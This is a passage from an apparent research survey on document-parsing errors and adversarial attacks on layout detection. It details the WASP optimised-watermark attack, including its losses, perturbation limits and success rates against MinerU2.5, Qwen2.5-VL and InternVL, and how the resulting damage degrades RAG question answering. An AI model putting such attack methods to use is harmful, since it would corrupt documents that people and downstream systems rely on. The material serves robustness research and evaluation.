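The order of the pieces matters as much as where the cut falls. Even if a cut leaves every word of a paragraph intact, the parser can put the halves in the wrong order and output "within 30 days Pay the invoice". On a page with several columns, it might also place another region between them. A split gives the reading-order stage more boxes to sort, and so more chances to make these mistakes.

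### Missing text, invented text and the wrong recogniser

A missed region leaves no trace in the output. If the detector misses the right column, the parser returns "Pay the invoice within 30 days". This is a complete and sensible instruction, so the reader has no reason to suspect that a condition about shipping is missing. The CER against the whole page is 27/57 = 0.47, but calculating it requires the correct text.

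A false region over blank paper often does nothing because there is no text to read, so Bourne and colleagues' measure gives it no penalty. This choice is sensible for clean pages but less safe for attacked ones, where the background may carry a texture. As described above, Baidu's service read text in blank areas of pages with Deng and colleagues' patch. A false region over real text can duplicate that text if the parser keeps both boxes.

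When a box is in the right place but has the wrong label, the parser sends its contents to the wrong recogniser or to none. In MinerU 0.8.1, for example, a paragraph labelled "footer" disappears, and one labelled "table" goes to a model designed for rows and cells. If a detector labels both columns of the example as one table, that model could place "Pay the invoice" and "Do not ship" in the same row. Software that reads the table row by row would then recreate the splice.

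If a parser doesn't run OCR on figures, text mislabelled "figure" may be kept only as an image. Mistaking a table for a chart carries a similar risk. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 44 parsing systems and found that several, in their default settings, described charts without extracting the data. Such a system might replace a table of sales figures with a sentence that describes it but leaves out the numbers. These outcomes depend on each parser's rules and defaults, so they will differ between products. *LED* defines wrong labels but doesn't trace their effect on the extracted text.

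### Predicting text errors from the boxes

MOTe (Missing, Overlap, Trespass and Excess) is meant to show how much damage comes from the layout by measuring how many errors would remain if the recogniser were perfect. Bourne and colleagues tested it on their generated pages.

They first group true regions into units that belong together in meaning and layout, such as the lines of one article in one column. Then they assign each predicted box to the unit it covers most. Missing ($\mathcal{M}$) is the share of the true text area that no box covers. Overlap ($\mathcal{O}$) is the area that boxes cover more than once, counting each additional layer, divided by the true text area. Trespass ($\mathcal{T}$) is the area that boxes cover in units other than their own, divided by the same total. Excess is the blank area inside boxes, which they report separately. The error is

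$$\text{MOTe}=\mathcal{M}+\mathcal{O}+\mathcal{T}$$

Missing areas cause deletions in the extracted text, overlaps cause repetitions, and trespass puts text in the wrong place. If characters are spread evenly and the order within each unit is recoverable, the resulting CER should be at least the larger of Missing and Overlap, and at most $\text{MOTe}+\mathcal{T}$.

MOTe already includes trespass once, so the upper limit counts it twice. It does so because a misplaced character can require two edits, a deletion where it is and an insertion where it belongs. The lower limit excludes trespass because trespass can be harmless, as when a box extends into the next paragraph of the same column.

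In the two-column example, the single box covers everything once, so $\mathcal{M}$ and $\mathcal{O}$ are 0. If area is proportional to the number of characters, the box belongs to the left column and trespasses on the right, and $\mathcal{T}$ is 26/56 = 0.46. The limits on CER are then 0 and 0.93, and the page's actual CER is 0.42, all of it caused by the layout.

F1 is less informative here. A box over two equal columns has an IoU of 0.5 with each, so at the usual threshold it counts as a correct detection of one of them. Bourne and colleagues also constructed a two-column page of four-letter words on which every box passed the threshold and F1 was 1. The text still had errors in six of eight lines, with a CER of up to 0.50 for a pair of lines.

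They tested the measure by running five layout detectors on the generated pages and extracting the characters inside the predicted boxes without recognition errors. The absolute rank correlation with CER was 0.82 for MOTe and 0.54 for F1. When two detectors produced different amounts of text error on the same page, the one with less error had the better MOTe score 86 per cent of the time and the better F1 score 68 per cent of the time. The upper limit on CER held for 99.9 per cent of the predictions and the lower limit for 82 per cent.

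In a further test with simulated boxes, the upper limit on CER failed mainly when boxes split the text down the middle, as in the vertical cut above. Those two boxes lie within the same unit, don't overlap, and together cover all the text. MOTe and the upper limit are therefore both 0, but the actual CER is 0.50. An attacker who could produce such cuts would damage the text without raising MOTe. The experiments also couldn't detect wrong labels because they treated all regions as one class, although the framework includes an extension for several classes.

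Bourne and colleagues also tested the five detectors on 49 pages of *The Spiritualist*, a nineteenth-century newspaper usually printed in three columns. Two of them, PP-DocLayout-M and PP-DocLayout-S, failed badly, returning about two boxes the size of the page. Their trespass scores were 0.74 and 0.70, compared with 0.03 or less for the other three. Almost no text was missing. Nobody had attacked these pages, but an attacker might want this kind of merge.

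### Right words in the wrong order

A second study of the same newspaper put real recognisers behind these detectors. Bourne, Simbeye and Nockels (2026), in *The Character Error Vector*, wanted to separate layout errors from recognition errors in the extracted text. They ignore the order of the characters and count how often each one occurs. For every page they compile four sets of counts:

- the true characters on the whole page;
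- the true characters that lie inside the predicted boxes;
- the recogniser's output when it reads the true regions;
- the recogniser's output when it reads the predicted boxes.

The difference between the first two sets is the layout error, since no recogniser is involved. The difference between the first and third is the recognition error, since the regions are correct. Comparing the second and fourth shows how well the recogniser performs on the predicted boxes. Comparing the first and fourth gives the total error, which is not the sum of the separate errors.

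This method needs the position of every character, which few datasets record. Estimating positions from word boxes introduced an error of only 1.4 per cent in a test on generated pages, so word boxes were also used to estimate positions in the newspaper. Estimates from paragraph boxes were useless.

One of their scores, SpACER, resembles CER without the order:

$$\text{SpACER}=\frac{D+\sum_c |g_c-p_c|}{2C}$$

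Here $g_c$ and $p_c$ are the numbers of times character $c$ occurs in the correct text and in the output, $C$ is the length of the correct text, and $D$ is how many characters shorter the output is. This table shows both measures for the example page, counting spaces as characters.

| Output | CER | SpACER |
|---|---|---|
| "80 days" instead of "30 days" | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Right column missing | 0.47 | 0.47 |
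| Both columns read straight across | 0.42 | 0 |

SpACER works well for misread and missing characters, but it gives the spliced text a perfect score because every character is present in the right number. Counting whole words would not help, since all the words are present too.

The same thing happened on real pages. These are the total SpACER errors for two of the detectors with each recogniser:

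| Detector | PaddleOCR | EasyOCR | Tesseract | TrOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 0.009 | 0.031 | 0.009 | 0.036 |
| PP-DocLayout-M | 0.006 | 0.033 | 0.126 | 0.160 |

Of the twenty combinations of detector and recogniser, the lowest error came from PaddleOCR paired with PP-DocLayout-M or PP-DocLayout-S, which tied to three decimal places. But these were the two detectors that drew boxes around whole pages. Bourne and colleagues read PaddleOCR's output for the first page, using boxes from PP-DocLayout-S, and found well-recognised words in an unusable order, although the page's SpACER error was 0.007. The output began "THE HANDLING OF inches of Mr. Saul's and Mr. Hurt's hands, and they", which joins a headline in one column to a sentence in the next.

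PP-DocLayout-M had a layout error of 0.001, much better than Heron's 0.013, because a box around the whole page captures nearly every character exactly once. Separating the errors by source therefore misses the problem, but measuring the geometry reveals it. On COTe, an earlier version of MOTe in which 1 is perfect, PP-DocLayout-M scored 0.126 and Heron 0.843.

The same merged boxes affected Tesseract differently, because the wide crops caused misreadings as well as a wrong order. Its error rose from 0.009 with Heron to 0.126 with PP-DocLayout-M, and its output for the first page was mostly noise, with few correctly spelled words. Someone who saw only this text would probably blame the recogniser, even though it read the same newspaper well with better boxes. An attack on the layout can therefore look like scrambled text in one product and like bad OCR in another.

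Bourne and colleagues suggest a simple test for cases where character positions are unknown. If the error on the true regions is at least half the total error, recognition is the main problem; otherwise, layout is. Over 980 combinations of page, detector and recogniser, this rule reached an F1 of 0.74 when they counted all pages from the two failing detectors as layout failures. Requiring a COTe of at least 0.5 before attributing the error to recognition raised the F1 to 0.91. The test needs known correct regions and text, so it suits a laboratory better than a company that receives an unknown document.

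Layout errors also explain much of the damage in at least one model that reads whole pages. The median page error of olmOCR was 0.106, but its average error was 0.005 when it received the true regions one at a time. This comparison doesn't work for Granite-Docling and dots.MOCR, which did much worse on separate regions than on full pages, probably because they were designed for full pages.

Experiments on attacks need a measure that checks position and text together. Chen and colleagues use one in their audit, the Block-level Structural Loss Rate (B-SLR). It counts the regions of the clean output that, after a perturbation, have no counterpart that adequately matches both their position and their text.

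### How serious the errors are for a reader

CER and the other scores count differences without weighting them by their consequences. Doulcet and colleagues first decided how serious each kind of error is for someone who uses the text, then built scores to match. A critical error, which can mislead the reader, must lower the score of an otherwise correct page by at least 10 points out of 100. A major error must lower it by at least 5, and a harmless variation must not lower it at all. They list some errors as debatable because their importance depends on the application.

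The first and last columns below come from their policy for text. The middle column is an inference about which box errors could be responsible.

| Change to the text | Possible layout cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Lines read straight across columns | Merge of neighbouring columns | Critical |
| Whole paragraphs missing | Miss, or a paragraph labelled as a footer | Critical |
| Invented sentences | False region | Critical |
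| Paragraph repeated | Duplicate boxes | Major |
| Paragraphs shuffled | Wrong reading order | Major |
| Sentence cut off at the end of a column | Box that stops too soon | Major |
| Columns in reverse order | Wrong reading order | Debatable |
| Table flattened into lines | Table labelled as text | Debatable |
| Paragraphs run together | Merge of paragraphs in one column | Harmless |

The table puts text read across columns in the same class as a reversed negation or a wrong digit in an amount. That is reasonable, because the splice in the example turned two instructions into a third. The table also separates merges across columns from merges within a column, as the trespass results suggest it should.

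The ratings are the judgement of the people who wrote them, as those people acknowledge. They all work for LlamaIndex, which sells the document parser they rank first. This is a reason to be cautious about the ranking, but it matters less to whether spliced columns mislead a reader.

Doulcet and colleagues then checked how well existing metrics follow their policy. They made one kind of change at a time to correct outputs from 100 pages and measured how the scores changed. On a scale where 100 means full agreement, OmniDocBench's text edit distance reached 29.5 and their own text metric reached 88.5. Their metric had an advantage because they had tuned it on the same kinds of test cases.

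One weakness of edit distance is its sensitivity to column order, described earlier. If a parser returned the example's right column before the left, both instructions would be intact, but the CER would be higher than the spliced version's 0.42. Ranking attacks by CER alone would therefore rate the swap as more damaging than the splice.

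## An adversarial watermark that breaks the layout stage

The experiments with background textures didn't measure the effect on a parser's output, only on the boxes, and the newspaper tests traced bad boxes into the text only on unattacked pages. Han and colleagues attacked the layout stage and ran a complete parser on the attacked pages. Their method, WASP, turns an ordinary visible watermark into the attack. The parser, MinerU2.5, finds regions on a thumbnail of the page and then reads crops at full resolution.

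### What the attacker changes

The watermark is the word "confidential", rotated by 45 degrees and repeated across the page in black at 30 per cent opacity. The type is 24 pixels in size, or about 2 millimetres on the example page. Organisations use such marks to show who owns a document or how to handle it, and often keep them in shared and stored copies. Removing one would delete information the owner wants to keep.

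The strokes cover about 8 per cent of the page. The attacker changes only the pixels inside them, each by up to 0.5 and by the same amount in red, green and blue. A plain stroke on white paper has a value of 0.7, so an optimised stroke there can take any value from 0.2 to 1. Where a stroke crosses a black letter, it can lighten that part of the letter to mid-grey.

*FAWA* (Chen, Sun and Xu, 2020) had already used an attack disguised as a watermark to make a character recogniser misread words. WASP instead targets the model's internal representation of the whole page.

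### A loss that needs no question or answer

MinerU2.5's vision encoder turns the image into visual tokens, each a list of numbers describing one patch of the page. Its language model then uses the tokens to write out the boxes. In the layout pass, each token represents 28 by 28 pixels of the thumbnail, which gives a grid of 37 by 37 tokens. On the example page, one token covers about 67 by 95 original pixels.

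WASP changes the strokes so that these tokens stop resembling the tokens of the clean page. It measures resemblance by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tokens point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. With $z_i(x)$ for token $i$ of the clean page, $z_i(x')$ for the same token of the attacked page and $N$ for the number of tokens, the token hinge loss is

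$$L_{\text{hinge}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\cos(z_i(x'),z_i(x))\big)$$

The attacker minimises this loss. Once a token is at right angles to its clean version, it adds nothing to the sum, so only tokens that still resemble the originals affect the next step.

An average over all tokens has a weakness, because a small region can stay almost intact without raising it much. Han and colleagues therefore also use a grouped version, called BAL. It divides the tokens into $R$ groups, computes the mean hinge value $h_r$ within each group, and combines the means as

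$$L_{\text{BAL}}=\frac{1}{\beta}\log\Big(\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}e^{\beta h_r}\Big),\qquad \beta=10$$

The exponential gives most of the weight to the group that still looks most like the clean page. Suppose the body text has 900 tokens with a mean of 0.1 and a table has 100 tokens with a mean of 0.9. The hinge loss is 0.18, which suggests that the attack is nearly complete. The grouped loss is 0.83, and the table gets over 99.9 per cent of the weight in its gradient.

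For MinerU2.5, the groups are the nine cells of a three-by-three grid, each with 144 to 169 tokens. The cells are almost equal in size, so the grouping can't isolate a small region as precisely as in the example. The full objective also penalises large changes and rough textures. The attacker runs 250 updates and keeps the image with the lowest total loss.

Both losses compare the attacked page with its clean copy, so the attacker needs only the page and the encoder. The losses don't use a question, an answer, a parsing instruction or any text from the model, so one altered image can disrupt any task that depends on the same tokens.

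Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VEAttack*, used the same principle on photographs, with a change of at most 4/255 per pixel. They report that it reduced performance by 94.5 per cent on image captioning and by 75.7 per cent on question answering. They also showed why the language model can't be shielded by the layer that connects it to the encoder. If that layer multiplies the tokens by a matrix $W$, a change $\Delta z$ in the tokens reaches the language model with a size of at least

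$$\sigma_{\min}(W)\,\lVert\Delta z\rVert$$

where $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest singular value of $W$, the least by which the matrix can stretch any input. If this value is above zero, the layer can't cancel the change. The proof covers models with a linear connecting layer. It guarantees that the language model receives a different input, but not that its output will be wrong. Han and colleagues measure MinerU2.5's tokens after the connecting layer, just before they enter the language model, so they don't need this guarantee. They still had to run the parser to find out what happens to the text.

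### What happened to the extracted text

The attack covered all 1,651 pages of OmniDocBench. The *OvisOCR2 Technical Report* (2026) says these pages span ten types of document and include a subset with complex structure. The plain watermark raised the mean text edit distance only slightly, from 0.055 to 0.064. The optimised watermark raised it to 0.839, which is 0.775 higher than with the plain watermark (95 per cent confidence interval 0.758 to 0.791).

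The watermark also made table and formula extraction worse. *Youtu-Parsing-Omni* (2026) defines the benchmark's scores for both. TEDS measures how similar two HTML tables are in structure and content, and CDM renders the predicted and correct formulas as images and compares their characters. A perfect result scores 1 on either measure. The clean scores below come from a separate run of the same parser, reported in *MinerU2.5-Pro*, and the attacked scores come from Han and colleagues.

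| Score | Clean pages | Attacked pages |
|---|---|---|
| Text edit distance (lower is better) | 0.045 | 0.839 |
| Reading-order edit distance (lower is better) | 0.130 | 0.841 |
| Table similarity, TEDS (higher is better) | 0.879 | 0.167 |
| Formula match, CDM (higher is better) | 0.956 | 0.097 |

The clean column is an approximate baseline, since Han and colleagues measured slightly worse clean scores in their own run, 0.055 for text and 0.846 for tables. The plain watermark lowered their table score to 0.810. The edit distance for formulas, which is not in the table, was 0.905 after the attack.

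A text distance of 0.839 suggests that most of the text was missing or too badly damaged to match. Shuffled paragraphs alone are unlikely to produce such a high distance. *OmniDocBench* (Ouyang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) first matches each predicted paragraph to its closest counterpart in the correct text, and joins neighbouring paragraphs when this improves the match. A paragraph that is intact but in the wrong place can therefore still score well, as can one that the parser has split cleanly in two.

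The reading-order score is harder to interpret because missing blocks can also raise it. If a page has eight blocks and the parser returns only the first two, in the correct order, restoring the full sequence takes six insertions, so the distance is 6/8, or 0.75. The score of 0.841 under attack therefore doesn't show how often the parser put the surviving text in the wrong order.

### Swapping the boxes

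It isn't possible to tell from these scores alone which stage failed. The strokes cross letters as well as blank paper, so the layout pass might have drawn wrong boxes, or the recognition pass might have misread the crops. Han and colleagues distinguished between the two explanations with a swap on 200 randomly chosen pages, using attacks of 300 updates.

They combined the routing from one version of a page with the image content of the other. With clean routing and attacked content, the parser crops the attacked page using the boxes it found on the clean page. With attacked routing and clean content, it does the reverse. The table gives the mean text edit distance over the 191 pages with a text score.

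| Routing | Content | Text edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.062 |
| Attacked | Attacked | 0.847 |
| Clean | Attacked | 0.072 |
| Attacked | Clean | 0.843 |

Restoring the clean routing removed almost 99 per cent of the damage, even though every crop still contained the adversarial strokes. Restoring the clean content removed only about 0.5 per cent. The remaining difference between 0.062 and 0.072 is probably unimportant, because a plain watermark on the same pages gave 0.055, slightly better than no watermark.

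This is strong evidence that the damage to the text passed through the layout stage, because the swap changes one component while holding the other fixed, which a comparison of box scores with text scores can't do. It also confirms the earlier argument about one-way pipelines, since the recogniser received clean, legible crops of the wrong places.

On 37 of the 200 attacked pages, the layout pass returned no boxes. These pages account for only part of the average distance. Even if all 37 are among the 191 pages with a text score and each has a distance of 1, the others average about 0.81.

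The mean share of the true content inside the boxes fell from 0.895 to 0.407. The 37 empty layouts cover nothing, so the boxes on the other 163 pages must cover about half of the content on average. The text from those pages was much more than half wrong, so missed regions seem to explain only part of the errors. Some text may have been inside boxes that ran across columns, cut through lines or had the wrong label. This inference is rough because pictures and tables also count as content, and a page's covered area can differ from its share of characters.

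Han and colleagues don't report how often the attack caused merges, splits or wrong labels, so WASP shows that an attacker can disrupt the layout stage as a whole, but not that they can choose a particular topology failure. It also doesn't test the close contests between boxes described earlier. MinerU2.5 writes its boxes as text without confidence scores, so the attack doesn't work by reversing a ranking in non-maximum suppression (NMS).

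Recognition may still be vulnerable, despite the low error with clean routing. MinerU2.5 uses the same model for both passes, but the attacker optimised the strokes only for the thumbnail. In the recognition pass, the strokes appear at a different scale and are divided differently into tokens, so a pattern that disrupts the first pass may have little effect on the second. Niu and colleagues also included watermarks among the simulated defects in the training data, which gave the model some preparation for ordinary marks. Because the weights are public, an attacker could add the recognition crops to the loss, but Han and colleagues didn't try this.

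### The attack on models that read whole pages

Han and colleagues also attacked Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL2.5-8B, two general vision-language models that answer questions directly from the page image. They used 1,285 pages and 5,349 questions from DocVQA, a collection of questions about scanned documents, and a language model judged the answers. The attack success rate is the share of answers that were correct on the clean page but wrong, irrelevant or missing on the attacked one.

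The grouped loss had a success rate of 96.8 per cent on Qwen and 71.9 per cent on InternVL, compared with 87.6 and 69.7 per cent for the plain hinge loss. The larger gain on Qwen may come from how the tokens were grouped. For Qwen, the groups followed the layout boxes that MinerU2.5 found on the clean page, so even a small text region could form its own group. InternVL divides a page into square tiles, and each tile formed a group even if it contained several regions. The experiment didn't test this explanation separately.

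*Visually Legible but Adversarial* (2026), an earlier version of the same paper with a slightly different attack, compares the attack with several controls. It scores Qwen's answers by their similarity to the correct ones, where 1 is perfect. Clean pages scored 0.939, and the attack reduced this to 0.212. The same watermark without optimisation scored 0.932, and random changes of equal strength inside the same strokes scored 0.933. Optimised solid rectangles of nearly the same total area scored 0.276. The drop therefore came mainly from the optimised pixel values, and letter shapes gave only a small advantage.

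The attack's success depends more on how much of the page the watermark covers than on its wording. On a subset of 200 pages, the success rate against InternVL rose from 23.5 per cent when the strokes covered 2 per cent of the page to 44.2 per cent at 4 per cent, 72.0 per cent at 8 per cent and 77.6 per cent at 10 per cent. Replacing "confidential" with "copyright" at 8 per cent coverage made no clear difference (72.9 per cent).

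### A watermark beside the text

A watermark can interfere with reading simply by covering letters. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues made two versions of each of 200 pages, with the same number of marks and the same stroke area. One version placed the marks mainly over text, covering 26 per cent of the dark pixels in text regions. The other placed them mainly over the background, covering about 1.3 per cent of those pixels. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

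| Model | Placement | Plain watermark | Random changes | WASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | Over text | 4.6 | 6.3 | 96.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Over background | 1.4 | 1.7 | 99.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | Over text | 11.7 | 11.1 | 64.1 |
| InternVL2.5 | Over background | 4.1 | 3.5 | 21.6 |

Keeping the attack almost entirely off the text doesn't reduce its success rate on Qwen, but cuts it by about two-thirds on InternVL. Han and colleagues suggest that Qwen's encoder lets distant parts of the page influence one another, so marks in the margin can change the tokens for a paragraph. InternVL encodes its tiles separately and adds a thumbnail of the whole page, which may limit how far a disturbance spreads.

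They didn't repeat this test on MinerU2.5. Its layout pass encodes the whole page in one view, as Qwen does. Niu and colleagues also rejected window attention, which restricts many of the encoder's layers to small neighbourhoods, because it made parsing worse. Marks in the margins might therefore be enough to disrupt MinerU2.5's boxes, although this is an inference from its design.

### How much ordinary watermarks interfere

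Watermarks can reduce some models' accuracy even when nobody has optimised them to do so. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How does Watermarking Affect Visual Language Models in Document Understanding?*, varied the position and wording of visible watermarks and measured how accurately models answered questions about the documents. The largest drop in accuracy was 36 per cent, on InternVL2.5, while Qwen2.5-VL was barely affected. Marks scattered over the page reduced accuracy more than marks in one place, and meaningful words reduced it more than shapes that only covered the content.

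Xu and colleagues found that a watermark's wording mattered, while changing the word in WASP made no clear difference. These results are compatible because the experiments used different kinds of marks. Xu and colleagues studied marks with fixed pixels, whose meaning could distract a model. In WASP, the optimised pixels cause most of the damage, so the word's meaning can add little.

A large visible watermark can do much less harm than a small optimised one. The earlier version of the WASP paper tested a watermark modelled on those of Xu and colleagues. It covered 46.5 per cent of the page, almost six times the area of the adversarial one, yet Qwen's answer score fell only from 0.939 to 0.923.

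Ouyang and colleagues compared how parsers from 2024 performed on pages that already had watermarks and on pages with no special visual problem. The results vary widely. For the MinerU version of the time, text edit distance was 0.151 on watermarked pages and 0.079 on ordinary pages. For Marker, it was 0.484 and 0.062. InternVL2-76B did better on the watermarked pages, with 0.197 against 0.261. These figures compare different pages, so layout, language or scan quality may explain part of each gap. The plain-watermark test on MinerU2.5 is a better comparison because it adds the mark to the same pages. The increase in that test was less than 0.01.

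### Readability, transfer and cost

People still found nearly all the attacked pages readable. Fifteen volunteers each judged whether all the original text was readable in 200 images, without knowing which ones were attacked. They answered yes for 99.2 per cent of clean pages, 98.4 per cent of pages with the plain watermark, 97.9 per cent of pages attacked for Qwen and 97.6 per cent of pages attacked for InternVL. The volunteers didn't have to transcribe anything, so the figures measure perceived readability. Han and colleagues didn't ask whether the watermark looked suspicious, or include the pages made to attack MinerU2.5.

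An attacker who doesn't know the target model has a harder task. The next table shows Han and colleagues' results from preparing pages on one model and testing them unchanged on another. The last two columns give success rates on the tested model, in per cent.

| Prepared on | Tested on | Plain watermark | Transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.6 Mistral | LLaVA-v1.6 Vicuna | 24.2 | 66.3 |
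| InternVL-8B | InternVL-2B | 12.1 | 50.1 |
| Qwen-7B | Qwen-3B | 6.1 | 17.1 |
| InternVL-8B | Qwen-7B | 5.2 | 11.4 |
| Qwen-7B | InternVL-8B | 9.5 | 12.3 |

The attack can transfer strongly between related models, but not reliably, as the Qwen pair shows. Between the two families, it added only 3 to 6 percentage points to the effect of a plain watermark. None of these tests involved a parser, so they don't show whether a page prepared on MinerU2.5 would also mislead MinerU2.5-Pro or a pipeline with a separate layout detector. The attack can also depend on the exact image size, since resizing the page greatly weakened it on Qwen.

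The attacker also has to repeat the optimisation for every page. On DocVQA, it averaged 1,041 seconds per page for Qwen and 470 seconds for InternVL, excluding model loading. Han and colleagues give no time for MinerU2.5. A sender who wants to alter one page of a contract can easily spare 17 minutes. At the same speed, a publisher protecting a 300-page book would need about 87 hours, and might have to start again for each family of models. The reusable background patch by Deng and colleagues avoids this repetition.

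## What the damaged text does to question answering and search

People more often use a parser's output for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) than read it from start to finish. Software stores the text, searches it when someone asks a question, and passes the best matches to a language model, which writes the answer. In basic RAG, the model receives no page image, so it can't check the extracted text against the original page.

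### From parsed text to an answer

The software first cuts the text into chunks. *Empirical Evaluation of PDF Parsing and Chunking for Financial Question Answering* (2026) notes that chunks that are too large bring in irrelevant material, which can make the answers worse. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Singh, 2026) compares three ways of cutting. The simplest starts a new chunk every 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). The second aims for the same length but cuts between sentences. The third groups the text under its headings and repeats the heading at the top of each chunk.

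A retriever then ranks the chunks against the question. Keyword retrieval, usually with a formula called BM25, scores chunks higher if they contain the question's words, especially rare ones. Dense retrieval uses a neural network to turn the question and each chunk into lists of numbers, and ranks the chunks by how similar their lists are to the question's. The language model receives the top few chunks.

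Layout errors affect these steps differently. The earlier example page has "Pay the invoice within 30 days" in one column and "Do not ship before payment" in the other. If the parser drops the line "within 30 days", a question about when to pay still matches "Pay the invoice", so the retriever finds the right chunk. But the chunk no longer contains the deadline, so the model can only report that it is missing or generate a guess.

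If one box merges the columns, the extracted text contains the false instruction "Do not ship within 30 days". If both columns were in one chunk anyway, the chunk's BM25 score doesn't change, because BM25 ignores word order, but the model may repeat the false instruction. With longer columns, a 400-character chunk that used to come from one article now holds about 200 characters from each of two, so it also matches a question about either article less well.

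A wrong reading order does the most harm at the edges of chunks, where it can separate a sentence from its continuation. If the software copies headings into chunks, a misplaced heading could end up on text from another section. These effects follow from how the methods work, and there is some evidence that column errors hurt dense retrieval in practice. *Revise* (2026), which describes an OCR correction system, reports that repairing column alignment alone substantially improved dense retrieval on DUDE, a document collection with very regular columns.

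### What a thin mark costs

Chen and colleagues measured how small, deliberate page changes affect question answering and retrieval. They used 349 pages and 975 questions written by a language model, DeepSeek, each with a short answer copied from the page. MinerU and PP-StructureV3 parsed four versions of every page: the clean page, one with a small erased patch (0.10 per cent of the page), one with a mark aimed at the page's structure (0.11 per cent), and one with a large erased area (16.6 per cent).

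They tested answering and retrieval separately. To test answering, they gave DeepSeek the text of the whole page and asked it to copy out the shortest answer or report that there was none. To test retrieval, they split the page's text into chunks of about 400 characters and checked whether any of the top five chunks contained the answer. In the table, exact match is the share of answers identical to the reference answer, and all figures are percentages.

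| Parser | Page | Exact match | Answer missing from text | Found by BM25 | Found by dense retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU | Clean | 63.5 | 0.0 | 94.6 | 93.6 |
| MinerU | Small erasure | 63.1 | 1.1 | 93.8 | 92.8 |
| MinerU | Structural mark | 56.2 | 13.7 | 81.0 | 80.4 |
| MinerU | Large erasure | 38.8 | 36.8 | 58.8 | 59.4 |
| PP-StructureV3 | Clean | 63.6 | 0.0 | 94.7 | 95.1 |
| PP-StructureV3 | Small erasure | 63.1 | 2.3 | 92.9 | 93.4 |
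| PP-StructureV3 | Structural mark | 58.1 | 12.2 | 83.1 | 83.5 |
| PP-StructureV3 | Large erasure | 38.4 | 39.6 | 57.9 | 58.7 |

With MinerU, the small erasure reduced the number of correct answers by about 4 out of 975, and the structural mark reduced it by about 71. The large erasure did a little over three times as much damage as the mark but covered 150 times the area.

Missing text is enough to explain the drop in exact match. With MinerU, 13.7 per cent of answers disappeared from the extracted text. If DeepSeek failed on all of those questions and did as well as before on the others, its score would fall by 0.137 × 63.5 = 8.7 points. The actual drop was 7.3 points. For PP-StructureV3, the same calculation gives 7.8 points, and the actual drop was 5.5. These figures therefore provide no evidence that scrambled text also misled the model. But an answer counts as missing whenever its exact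 wording is absent, so some of these answers may still have been in the text, but broken up.

Retrieval follows the same pattern. After the structural mark, 86.3 per cent of the answers were still in MinerU's text. BM25 found 81.0 per cent of all the answers, which is 94 per cent of those still in the text and almost the same rate as on clean pages. The mark therefore removed answers but hardly affected the ranking of what was left.

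Chen and colleagues also ran a stricter test, which checked whether the top five chunks contained the passage that supports the answer. With MinerU and BM25, the pass rate fell from 68.7 per cent on clean pages to 49.2 per cent with the structural mark. That is a loss of 19.5 points, compared with 13.6 points when the test looked only for the answer. So in some cases a short answer such as "30 days" probably survived while the text around it was lost or damaged, and a reader of that chunk might not know what the 30 days refer to.

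Changing the answering model made little difference. The table shows how many points lower exact match was with the structural mark than with the small erasure.

| Answering model | MinerU | PP-StructureV3 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 6.9 | 5.0 |
| GLM-4-Plus | 6.1 | 4.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

This is what one would expect if the main problem is missing text, since no model can copy out an answer that isn't there.

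For comparison, Singh measured how much of the evidence for 800 questions survived ordinary parsing and chunking of four Indian government documents. The average was between 98.3 and 99.8 per cent, depending on the combination of methods. But the test accepted any chunk that contained 80 per cent of the evidence's tokens in any order, so even text read straight across two columns could have passed.

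### Limits of the experiment

Chen and colleagues kept a question only if its answer appeared word for word in both parsers' clean output. This makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out passages that either parser already misread. The questions were also simple. About two-thirds asked for a phrase from the text, most of the others asked for a title or a number, and none required several steps of reasoning.

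The retriever searched only the page the question came from. A page of 3,000 characters yields about eight chunks, so the top five cover more than half of it, and a ranking error has little chance of affecting the results. In a company archive, a damaged chunk would compete with intact chunks from thousands of other pages. That could make the loss worse, or hide it if another document states the same fact.

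The experiment also provides little evidence about a sender who wants one particular clause to disappear. Such a sender would place the mark on the clause itself, but the marks in the experiment were aimed at the page's structure rather than the answers, and the figures are averages over all questions.

### A smaller effect on a vision-language parser

Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison with PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, a parser that is built on a vision-language model but still returns a box, a label and text for each region. They reused 80 of the marked pages, with 221 questions. The figures below show how much more damage the structural mark did than the small erasure, in percentage points. Structural loss (B-SLR) is the share of regions lost.

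| Parser | Structural loss | Missing answers | BM25 loss | Dense retrieval loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MinerU | 11.6 | 12.7 | 13.1 | 12.2 |
| PP-StructureV3 | 10.0 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| PaddleOCR-VL-1.6 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 |

The extra structural loss in PaddleOCR-VL was statistically significant, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.1 to 10.0 points. Random variation in the parser is unlikely to have caused it, because ten repeated runs on clean pages gave identical output. But the intervals for missing answers and both kinds of retrieval included zero. A difference of 2.3 points on 221 questions is about five questions, so the sample was too small to show whether the structural damage reached the answers. Chen and colleagues warn against using these results to rank the parsers.

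### What ordinary parsing errors do

The largest study of how parsing errors affect RAG, *OCR Hinders RAG* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024; published at ICCV 2025), involves no attacker. The researchers collected 8,561 pages from textbooks, laws, financial reports, newspapers and other documents. They wrote 8,498 questions with the help of GPT-4o and compared text from several parsers with a corrected transcription.

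They measured how much of the evidence appeared in the top two chunks, how well a model answered when given the right page, and how well the complete system answered. Scores run from 0 to 100. The last column covers 691 questions that require joining two paragraphs in the right order, and the model was again given the right page.

| Text from | Evidence retrieved | Answers, right page given | Answers, complete system | Reading-order questions |
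|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected transcription | 70.0 | 43.9 | 36.1 | 28.2 |
| MinerU | 50.1 | 36.7 | 30.0 | 29.5 |
| Marker | 56.6 | 35.9 | 29.5 | 26.2 |
| GOT | 45.4 | 27.8 | 24.6 | 7.1 |
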